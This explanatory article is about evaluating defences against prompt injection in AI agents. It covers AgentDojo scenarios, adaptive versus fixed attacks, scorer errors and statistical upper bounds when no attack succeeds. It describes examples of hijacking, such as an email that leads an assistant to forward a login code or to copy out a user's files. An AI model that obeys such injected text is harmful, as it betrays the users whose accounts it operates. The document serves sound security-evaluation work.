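# Attack success rates for prompt-injection defences: fixed templates, adaptive attackers and what a zero result means

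## Prompt injection and what an attack success rate counts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the model follows instructions contained in text that it should only process as data. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools, in this case one that reads the inbox and one that sends mail. One of the unread messages, sent by a stranger, asks the assistant to find the latest login security code in the inbox and forward it to an outside address. If the assistant forwards the code, the attacker has succeeded without direct access to the model or the user's account. If it then delivers the summary as requested, the user may notice nothing.

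This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a third party and reaches the model through material it reads. In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the attack "agent hijacking" and traces it to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as a single input.

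Defences fall into four families. Prompting defences change the text around the outside material. The developer wraps every tool output in special markers and tells the model to ignore instructions between them, or repeats the user's request after each tool call. Training defences change the model, for instance by training it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to injected text so that it becomes more likely to produce the safe ones. Detection defences add a second program, usually a classifier, that checks incoming material and stops the agent if it flags an injection. The fourth family limits the agent's actions, and these limits apply even when the model follows an injected instruction. For example, the agent may have to choose its tools before it reads any outside material, so an assistant with a reading task cannot use the tool that sends mail.

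In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) describe defences that rely on the model or a classifier as heuristics, which lower the rate of successful attacks but guarantee nothing. They advocate a rival approach, and their own system limits what the agent can do, but their point is hard to dispute because nobody can prove from a trained model's design that it will ignore the next injection. The case for a model-based or classifier-based defence therefore rests on tests.

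In a static evaluation, testers fix the attack texts in advance and don't change them in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker, who may be a person or a program, designs or revises the attack based on the defence or its responses. The difference matters because a defence can be good at stopping only particular texts. For example, a filter that deletes every email containing the opening sentence of a known attack would score perfectly against that attack, but anyone could defeat it by rewording the sentence. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, say it is "extremely easy" to build a fragile defence that thwarts any one specific attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, likewise argue that a fixed set of texts measures robustness to a frozen distribution, and that an adaptive adversary has no reason to stay inside it.

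### How AgentDojo turns cases into a number

AgentDojo, which CAISI describes as a leading open-source framework for this kind of test, simulates four environments: an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has invented data, a set of tools, and lists of user tasks and attacker goals. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An attacker goal might be to send a security code to the attacker's address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and each pair is one scenario.

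| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The environment's data contain placeholders where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each scenario, the test program takes a template, which is a fixed attack text with a slot for the attacker's goal, fills the slot and inserts the result into the placeholders. The designers also recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, so they can place the attack text where an agent doing the task will come across it. The agent then works on the user's request and encounters the attack text in a tool's output. When it stops, one program checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent solved the user's task, and another checks whether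 the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether a message with the code was sent to the attacker's address.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs rather than a language model as the scorer because an injection that took over the agent might also take over a model scoring it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so an agent that does so in 63 of the 629 scenarios has an ASR of 10 per cent.

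Papers that report attack success rates on AgentDojo use different sets of cases and different counting rules. The benchmark has grown since its first version, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal where the original paper had 629. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in the default scenarios and added goals of their own, including running a program from an untrusted address and copying out all of a user's cloud files. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses 130 pairs and counts a pair as a success for the attacker if at least one of several templates works. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes do the same, and say this models an adaptive attacker who picks the best attack for each case. The attack texts are still fixed in advance, though, so the test is static, with a counting rule more generous to the attacker. Taking the best of four templates for each case raised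 Debenedetti and colleagues' measured success rate by 10 per cent over the strongest single template, with no change in the agent.

### Usefulness beside security

An agent can score an ASR of zero across all 629 scenarios by refusing every request, since it then never forwards a security code. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report two measures of usefulness alongside the ASR. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which it completes the user's task with the attack text present and without harmful side effects.

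Benign utility and utility under attack are both necessary measures. The detector in the AgentDojo experiments aborts the agent whenever it flags a tool output, so stopping an attack also leaves the user's task unfinished, and anyone who can email the user can stop the assistant from working. This problem doesn't show up in benign utility, which is measured without attacks. Benign utility is needed to detect a second fault, which is that the detector raised enough false alarms to reduce usefulness significantly even when there was no attack.

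Defences can differ greatly in how many of the user's tasks they complete, and attack success rates alone don't show this. Seip and colleagues compared their own design, SA-CUA, with an earlier one, CaMeL-CUA, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL-CUA keeps the model that plans the actions from seeing the screen, while SA-CUA shows it the parts that outsiders cannot write to. On one set of tasks, with the same underlying model, SA-CUA kept the attack success rate at zero and completed 86.2 per cent of the user's tasks, compared with 18.5 per cent for CaMeL-CUA. These figures come from SA-CUA's developers.

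In the same way, a model can look secure because it is incapable. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, an independent researcher's audit of one injection benchmark, Shaw (2026) first gave each model ten trivial jobs that required a tool. One small coding model failed all ten because it produced free text instead of tool calls. Shaw lists its security as "unmeasurable", arguing that an agent that cannot act has a low ASR for reasons unrelated to any defence. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) saw a milder form of this in their comparison, where more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task.

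### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates (ASRs). They draw an analogy with clinical trials. Doctors use the survival rate among a trial's patients to estimate survival in a wider population, and they would not compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. An ASR also estimates an underlying probability, so it is meaningful only once somebody has specified which probability.

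They argue that three choices determine what an attack success rate measures: the distribution of goals the attacker might pursue, the conditions of the attack (the attacker's knowledge, resources and access) and the rule for what counts as success. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but they intend the argument to cover other attacks too, and it applies to prompt injection with little change.

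The choice of goals matters because some are much easier to achieve than others. CAISI tested five, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through downloading and running a malicious script, to copying out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rates for some goals were well above that and others well below. The same agent would therefore look safer if a tester left out the easy goals. The average also gives every goal equal weight, regardless of how much harm it would cause.

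Test conditions can matter as much. One AgentDojo template addresses the model on behalf of its user. With neutral wording, it succeeded in 45.8 per cent of scenarios against GPT-4o, then the strongest model on the benchmark's user tasks. When the attacker guessed the user's name incorrectly, the rate fell to 23.2 per cent. The attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know.

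Chouldechova and colleagues exempt one use of adversarial testing from these demands. If the aim is only to show that a weakness exists, one successful attack is enough and no rate is needed. A success rate of zero, however, can only be an estimate, and whoever reports one has to say what it estimates.

### One attempt or many

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same attack text can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds in a given scenario. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one success within *k* attempts is

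1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose *p* is 0.001. An attacker then has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 9.5 per cent in a hundred, and about 63 per cent in a thousand. If a tester runs a hundred such scenarios once each, the probability of seeing no successes is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. In that case the tester would correctly report an ASR of zero, even though an attacker with a thousand attempts would probably break the system.

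Whether an attacker could realistically make a thousand tries depends on the setting. CAISI recommends counting repeated attempts where an attacker can make them at little cost, as with email. Damianakis and Psounis point out, however, that every failed attempt gives someone a chance to catch the attacker. The formula also has limits. If the developer has removed the randomness, repeating the same text gives the same result, so *p* is 0 or 1. Nor does the formula describe an adaptive attacker who rewrites the text after each failure, because those attempts are not independent trials with a constant *p*.

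The formula also applies to only one scenario at a time. Across a benchmark, *p* varies, often from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and putting the average into the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, *p* might be 0.01 in every scenario in one set of a hundred, while in another set of a hundred the attack always succeeds in one scenario and never in the other 99. Both sets have an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt. With a hundred attempts at each scenario, the attacker can expect to break about 63 scenarios in the first set and exactly one in the second. Because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* grows, any error from using the average can only overstate the result.

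When CAISI staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the five goals rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every case had had a *p* of 0.57, the formula would have predicted virtually 100 per cent. Evidently the attacks succeeded almost at once for some combinations of task and goal and failed all 25 times for others. Measuring the success rate within *k* attempts therefore requires repeated attempts in each scenario, or at least a separate estimate of *p* for each one.

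Chouldechova and colleagues produced the converse effect. They sent 100 harmful requests, 49 times each, to two Llama 2 chat models, released by Meta in 2023, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Success per attempt stayed near 20 per cent across most settings, but success within 49 attempts rose with the temperature. This happened because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small chance per attempt, which becomes a much larger chance over 49 attempts.

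Chouldechova and colleagues then applied the point to a published comparison of jailbreak methods. In that study, Chu and colleagues had credited each method with a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but had given the plain request, with no jailbreak, a single attempt. The plain requests scored 0.31 against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and counted any success, the score was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88. The two teams used different scorers, so their figures are not exactly comparable. The requests were also mixed (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so 0.83 is a poor measure of danger even for that model, and it has no bearing on the models of 2026. The result does show how much a counting rule can change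 a score when no attack technique is used.

They also criticised a comparison by Huang and colleagues, which reported attack success rates of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an established one. The new method had 392 attempts per request, and a separate model selected the most promising response, while the established method had one attempt. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

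### When the scorer is wrong

Between the agent's behaviour and the reported rate stands a scorer, and scorers make mistakes. Call the true share of successful attacks *a*. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it takes for successes. If both rates are the same across trials, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

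expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

This formula gives an ASR of zero, whatever the value of *a*, if the scorer raises no false alarms and misses every real success, because both terms are then zero. Mei and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, found a similar case in which a scorer that matched fixed strings gave one jailbreak method a success rate of 0 on every model, while another scorer gave the same method a rate as high as 0.43.

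A scorer that misses only some successful attacks produces errors that are harder to notice. Suppose attacks really succeed in 2 per cent of cases and the tester runs 100 independent trials. The chance of recording no success is about 13 per cent with a perfect scorer, but about 37 per cent with one that misses half of the successes. The tester cannot correct a zero result afterwards from the result alone, because with no false positives the formula gives *a* = ASR / TPR, which is still zero for any nonzero TPR. Someone has to test the scorer on attacks known to have worked and count how many it recognises.

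A scorer can also make more errors on one system than on another, which can reverse their ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite figures from Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack. With a rule-based scorer, its success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a language model as the scorer, it was 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

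A scoring rule can also inflate the rate. Shaw's audit found a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, regardless of what the agent did with it. Many of the legitimate tasks needed the same tool, typically a database query, so an agent that ignored the injection and did its job counted as compromised. When Shaw rescored the same recorded runs with a rule that also checked the content of the tool call, the ASR fell from 21.7 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The original rule had misclassified 53 of the 258 runs.

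AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it produces exactly the state the attacker wanted. This strict rule is defensible, but it measures something narrower than readers may suppose. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that if the goal is to forward all unread mail to an outside address, an agent that forwards all but one message counts as having resisted the attack, and so does one that misspells the address. One of AgentDojo's travel goals had a success rate of zero against GPT-4o for a related reason. It required two unrelated actions, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one.

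Benchmarks for agents that browse the web sometimes report both how often an injection diverts the agent and how often the agent completes the attacker's task. In *ANGLER* (2026), the agent engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4 per cent of cases and reached the attacker's final goal in 17.1 per cent. WASP, a benchmark built on working copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit, also reports both rates, and counts diversion at any point. The diversion rate seems the better test of a defence that is supposed to keep the agent on the user's task, because a completion rate of zero may mean only that the agent started the attacker's task and failed to finish it.

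### Zeros that come from the test itself

Even with flawless scoring, the attack success rate will be zero if the agent never reads the attack. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the program inserted the attack text only when a free-form description of where to put it matched one of four exact phrases. For any other description, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. Of 43 attack texts, 39 never reached the agent, but all 43 counted as trials.

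Delivery can also fail when the text is in place but the task gives the agent no reason to look at it. WASP's original user task on GitLab was to comment on an issue, saying that somebody was working on it. The injection was in the issue's description, but *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) observes that an agent can post that comment without reading the issue. That paper's version of the task makes the comment's wording depend on whether the description mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read it.

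In other cases the agent reads the injection but could not or would not have carried out the goal, no matter who asked. Seip and colleagues noted that WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, while some of its attacker goals take many steps across several pages, so an agent may seem to resist an injection "only because following it is too much work". They varied the effort by using goals the agent could reach on the current page, one click away or several clicks away, and added a very easy goal that required only following a link. *Render Before Reading* reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default instructions, but in the records the agent often put off financial actions because the request left out details. To remove some of this hesitancy from the measurement, the experimenters then told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for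 clarification.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to investigate a suspicious zero. The attack success rate against a small model was 0 per cent on AgentDojo's workspace scenarios, with every defence and with none. The injected text did reach the model, according to the records. The model could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, as if by a user. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has a built-in option to run each attacker goal as an ordinary user task, which checks whether the agent is able to do it.

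Half of the goals were therefore impossible to achieve, and the tasks seem to explain why the attacks failed on the rest. When asked to read and summarise, the model answered the question and did nothing else. The same undefended model followed the injection 19 per cent of the time in the banking scenarios and 58 per cent in the Slack scenarios, where the user's own request involved sending money or posting a message. No defence could improve the result on the workspace scenarios with that model, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence.

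Shaw's software checks for such cases before the run. It will not start if the attack text has no valid location, if the user's task would never lead the agent to it, or if the attacker's goal depends on a tool that does not exist. The old benchmark had given Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an ASR of 62.8 per cent, largely because it delivered the same crude text repeatedly and counted legitimate tool use as compromise. Under the new rules, the attack succeeded in 0 of 43 cases. The model had read the injected text in 41 of those cases and had finished the user's task in 72 per cent of them, so neither missed delivery nor general incapacity explains the zero. Shaw still declines to call the model safe. His attacks were subtle, multi-step and fixed in advance, and he allows that a cruder text, or one adapted to the target, might have worked.

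## What zero successes in n trials can establish

Llama 3.1 8B resisted all 43 of Shaw's attacks, but a model on which such attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time could produce the same result. If each attack independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, all 43 would fail with probability 0.95^43, or about 11 per cent. A zero result can only rule out success rates above some level, which depends on the number of trials and how independent they are.

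### The upper bound

If *n* independent trials share the same success probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, just as repeated attempts at one scenario do. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Any larger *p* would produce zero successes in *n* trials less than 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no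 catastrophic blood vessel injuries. Depending on the study, the reports were compatible with a true injury rate of 4 in 1,000 or as much as 12 in 100. The approximation works well above about 30 trials. At 20 trials it gives 15 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 14 per cent.

AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chat models, has 520 prompts. If none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or 0.57 per cent. The rule of three, 3/n, gives 0.58 per cent.

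The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for any number of successes. A two-sided interval splits the 5 per cent error equally between its two ends, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the bound for 0 of 520 rises to 0.71 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, at 99 per cent confidence, for a single fixed prompt sent repeatedly to one model. There were no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bound from the first run therefore applies only to that prompt at that temperature.

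The 95 per cent describes the method. If many testers computed such bounds, and the assumptions held each time, at most 5 per cent of the bounds would be lower than the corresponding true rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, call the bound a worst-case figure and instead propose 2/(5*n*) as a point estimate, which they derive by minimising the largest expected error. They also warn that combining several worst-case figures in one calculation compounds the pessimism.

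If a developer tests a new defence by running each of five templates on 120 scenarios, and no attack succeeds in the 600 trials, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent. Quigley and colleagues' point estimate is 0.07 per cent. Both figures assume that the trials are independent.

### How the answer depends on a prior

A Bayesian analysis calculates how probable different values of *p* are, given the result. It needs a prior, a probability distribution for *p* before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly like a record of *a* successes in *a* + *b* earlier trials. After *n* trials without a success, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The analyst can then calculate the value that *p* is below with 95 per cent probability.

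For the 600 trials, a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives 0.50 per cent, practically the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for assuming as little as possible, gives 0.32 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that smaller values of *a* and *b* can bring the answer arbitrarily close to zero. With a zero count, the data don't outweigh the choice among such priors, as they soon do in many problems. Winkler and colleagues add that these symmetric priors put half their probability on values of *p* above 0.5, which few people would believe about a rare event.

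They recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. If the analyst centres the prior on that rate and allows a 5 per cent chance that the new risk exceeds 0.75 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk after the trial is 0.11 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under the rule of three.

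That reasoning depends on the new agent resembling the old one. A developer could likewise use the record of earlier defences as the prior for a new defence, but the answer would depend heavily on which record they chose. Success rates from fixed templates would make a low *p* look likely in advance, while those from attackers who knew the defence might favour a high one. With few trials, the choice matters even between priors meant to assume nothing about *p*. For 0 of 5, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is 39 per cent with the uniform prior and 31 per cent with the Jeffreys prior.

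Winkler and colleagues also describe a case in which using the upper bound is the less cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was about 2 per cent if the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, but about 5 per cent with their own best estimate of that rate. Likewise, if an injection detector has never raised a false alarm, assuming the highest false-alarm rate compatible with its record probably understates the chance that its next alarm is a real attack.

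### Six hundred trials or five

The 600 trials used only five attack texts. If the defence recognises a phrase in one of the templates, it will probably stop that template in all 120 scenarios, so the last hundred failed attacks add very little evidence to the first twenty.

The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how much success rates differ between templates. It is 0 if every template has the same success rate, and 1 if each template either always works or never works. Survey researchers correct for this correlation by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group. For 600 trials split equally between five templates, *m* is 120. If *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.1 = 12.9 and the effective sample size is about 47. With zero successes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate then rises from 0.5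 to 6.2 per cent.

This calculation is a heuristic. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, and 600/12.9 is not a count of real trials, so the binomial formula does not strictly apply to it. A beta-binomial model represents the grouping directly. It gives each template its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and treats the trials with any one template as independent once that probability is fixed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the chance that all *m* trials in a group fail:

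Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *m*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *m*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. They apply it to repeated attempts at one harmful request, but it works equally well for repeated uses of one template. The mean success rate is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so a correlation of 0.1 means that α + β = 9. Five templates all score zero with the fifth power of the probability above. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for the mean gives a bound of 2.4 per cent.

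| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 47 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

The beta-binomial figures depend on the shape of the beta distribution, so they may not be the right ones. Suppose 45 per cent of all templates work in about 17 per cent of scenarios and the rest never work. The correlation is again 0.1, but the mean success rate is now 7.6 per cent, higher than either figure in the table. Five templates picked at random would still all score zero about 5 per cent of the time, because all five would come from the group that never works. Five zeros are not enough to tell which of these shapes is correct.

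The bottom row of the table also gives an upper bound on the share of all templates that would work against the defence, where a template "works" if it succeeds often enough for 120 trials to reveal it. For this bound each template counts once, however many scenarios it runs on, so *n* is 5 and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. The calculation assumes that the five templates were drawn at random from the templates of interest, but a benchmark's designers usually pick theirs, often because those templates worked on an earlier model.

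A tester can make an upper bound look better by counting smaller units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 physical components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating regime turned the same result into 0 of 54 and lowered the bound to 5.4 per cent. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and labels the finer count descriptive.

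The gap was wider in Leong's (2026) *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, which examined whether a certain kind of attack on an agent's memory leaves a recognisable trace in the log of tool calls. In one condition, the trace appeared in 0 of 141 successful attacks. If those attacks are independent, a standard two-sided formula puts the upper limit on the trace's rate of appearance at 2.65 per cent. But they came from only nine effective clusters of test configurations, and with nine as the sample size, the limit is 29.9 per cent. Leong rejects the lower figure because the design does not support independence.

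The tester needs a value for *r* but cannot estimate it from all-zero data. The correlation compares differences between templates with differences within them, and if every trial fails there are no differences of either kind. A cluster bootstrap doesn't help, because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of results from the data. If every result is zero, every new sample contains only zeros, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Leong ran into this problem and fell back on a formula that uses the number of clusters.

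The correlation has to be estimated from other data. One option is to run the same templates and scenarios without the defence, where some attacks succeed and the tester can measure how much success rates differ between templates. This estimate may be too low for the defended system, because a detector that responds to a template's wording makes all of that template's trials succeed or fail together, which could raise the correlation well above its level in the undefended run. Values from other benchmarks give only a rough idea of what is plausible. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task in a pilot.

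A single *r* for templates doesn't account for any other correlation between results. If all five templates run on the same 120 scenarios, results will also cluster by scenario, and many scenarios share a user task or an attacker goal.

### How strong the evidence from a clean result is

Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind about a system, which an upper bound doesn't show. The calculation covers harmful requests to chat models and appears in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and recalculation confirms the main figures.

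Kaur first calculates how often a flawed model would pass the test. If a model's failure rate is 0.001 per prompt, the chance of no failures in 520 independent prompts is 0.999^520, or 59.4 per cent. Because such a model would pass more often than not, passing is weak evidence that a model's failure rate is any lower. If the failure rate is 0.01, the chance of passing falls to 0.5 per cent.

The likelihood ratio turns this into a measure of evidence. It divides the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate with an acceptable rate half as large. For a clean run the ratio is

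[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*.

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds between the two hypotheses would still give the higher rate a probability of 44 per cent. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent.

The strength of these conclusions depends on which hypotheses are compared, since a halved failure rate is hard to tell from the original. But even when the alternative is a system that never fails, the ratio for a failure rate of 0.001 is 0.594, so 500 prompts without a failure provide little evidence about failures that rare.

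Kaur uses the same calculation to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. When failures would be common, a clean result is surprising and therefore strong evidence. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards the halved rate, and AdvBench has more prompts than that. The number required rises roughly tenfold with each tenfold drop in the failure rate, to 4,602 prompts at 0.1 per cent and about 46,000 at 0.01 per cent. How much evidence a decision needs depends on the harm from being wrong. If deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1 per cent and 9,204 at 0.1 per cent.

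Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that produces one harmful response, and calculates that the clean run is 1.4 times as strong as evidence when the failure rate in question is 1 per cent. The ratio is correct when measured in bits, but both results favour a lower failure rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. Kaur explains this reversal later in the paper, but readers could take the headline comparison to mean that a clean result outweighs evidence of danger.

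Comparing two systems' attack success rates takes far more data than setting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in attack success rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Zero successful attacks in 600 trials therefore does not show that a new defence is better than an older one that let through two or three.

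These figures all assume independent trials, and Kaur acknowledges that clustering makes clean results more common and so less informative. In the 600-trial example, if the true average success rate is 1 per cent, the chance of zero successes is 0.2 per cent with independent trials but 29 per cent under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1. The likelihood ratio for a rate of 1 per cent against 0.5 per cent rises from about 0.05 to 0.54, so a clean result shifts the odds less than twofold instead of about twentyfold.

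Kaur's argument for benchmarks does apply to prompt injection if the claim is limited to the templates tested. Without a defence, one AgentDojo template succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of all scenarios. If such a template succeeds in 0 of 120 trials once a defence is in place, chance is not a credible explanation, and its success rate on similar scenarios is probably below 2.5 per cent, the bound for 120 independent trials. The developer with 600 trials and no successful attacks may therefore have very good evidence that the defence stops those five templates, but the evidence about other texts is much weaker.

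### Extrapolating from small samples to rare failures

Testers who cannot run tens of thousands of trials can look for signs of rare failures in a smaller set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. Of two queries that the model almost always refuses, one may have a failure probability of 0.005 and the other 0.00001, but testers would normally count both as zeros.

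The method converts each query's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With a test of 1,000 queries, for example, extending the line gives a predicted score for the worst query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used results from 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests, 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that modelled all the queries, including the typical ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. They tested Anthropic models from 2024 and extrapolated over at most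 three orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. They also assume that the upper tail of the scores follows a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme-value theory allows, and that the ten highest scores already lie in that tail. The misuse experiments further assume that adversaries do not adapt. Jones and colleagues state that they studied changes only in the number of queries, not in the kind, and note that real adversaries may adjust their queries in response to the model.

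Agents also present a practical obstacle. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specific output directly from the model. An injected agent may take many steps to reach the attacker's goal, so a tester would usually have to estimate the probability by running each scenario repeatedly. Running each of the 600 trials 100 times would take 60,000 runs, and if the attack succeeded in none of them, there would still be no line to fit. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling, they began with 100 outputs per query and went up to 500 for any topic on which fewer than ten queries had produced a failure.

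Feng and colleagues try each harmful request 100 times, fit a beta distribution to the requests' success probabilities and predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They assume that attempts at the same request are independent and that the attacker, the model, the scorer and the population of requests stay fixed. They note that a different set of requests may change the fitted values and therefore every forecast. Their method also needs some successes. If there are none, the data fit best when every success probability is practically zero, so the tester can only extrapolate from the original zero.

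Testers with access to a model's internal workings can find evidence of rare failures without waiting for one to appear in random samples. Nazeri and colleagues steer a search towards harmful continuations of one fixed prompt, then add up the probabilities the model assigns to the ones they find. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a harmful output, because any harmful continuations the search missed would only add to it. The method can show that a rate is above zero when ordinary sampling has found no failures, but it does not lower the upper bound. The guarantee applies only to that prompt and depends on the classifier that labels outputs as harmful.

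### Sampled attacks and chosen attacks

More trials lower the upper bound, and better models of correlation make it more reliable. But the bound still applies only to the average success rate over the distribution that the tested attacks came from, and an attacker does not have to draw from that distribution.

Suppose 100 of a million possible attack texts always work against a defence and the rest never do. A tester who picks 600 at random has a 94 per cent chance of finding none that work, and can then correctly report that the average success rate is probably below 0.5 per cent. The true average is 0.01 per cent. But this bound applies only to attacks picked at random, and an attacker who knows one of the 100 working texts will succeed every time.

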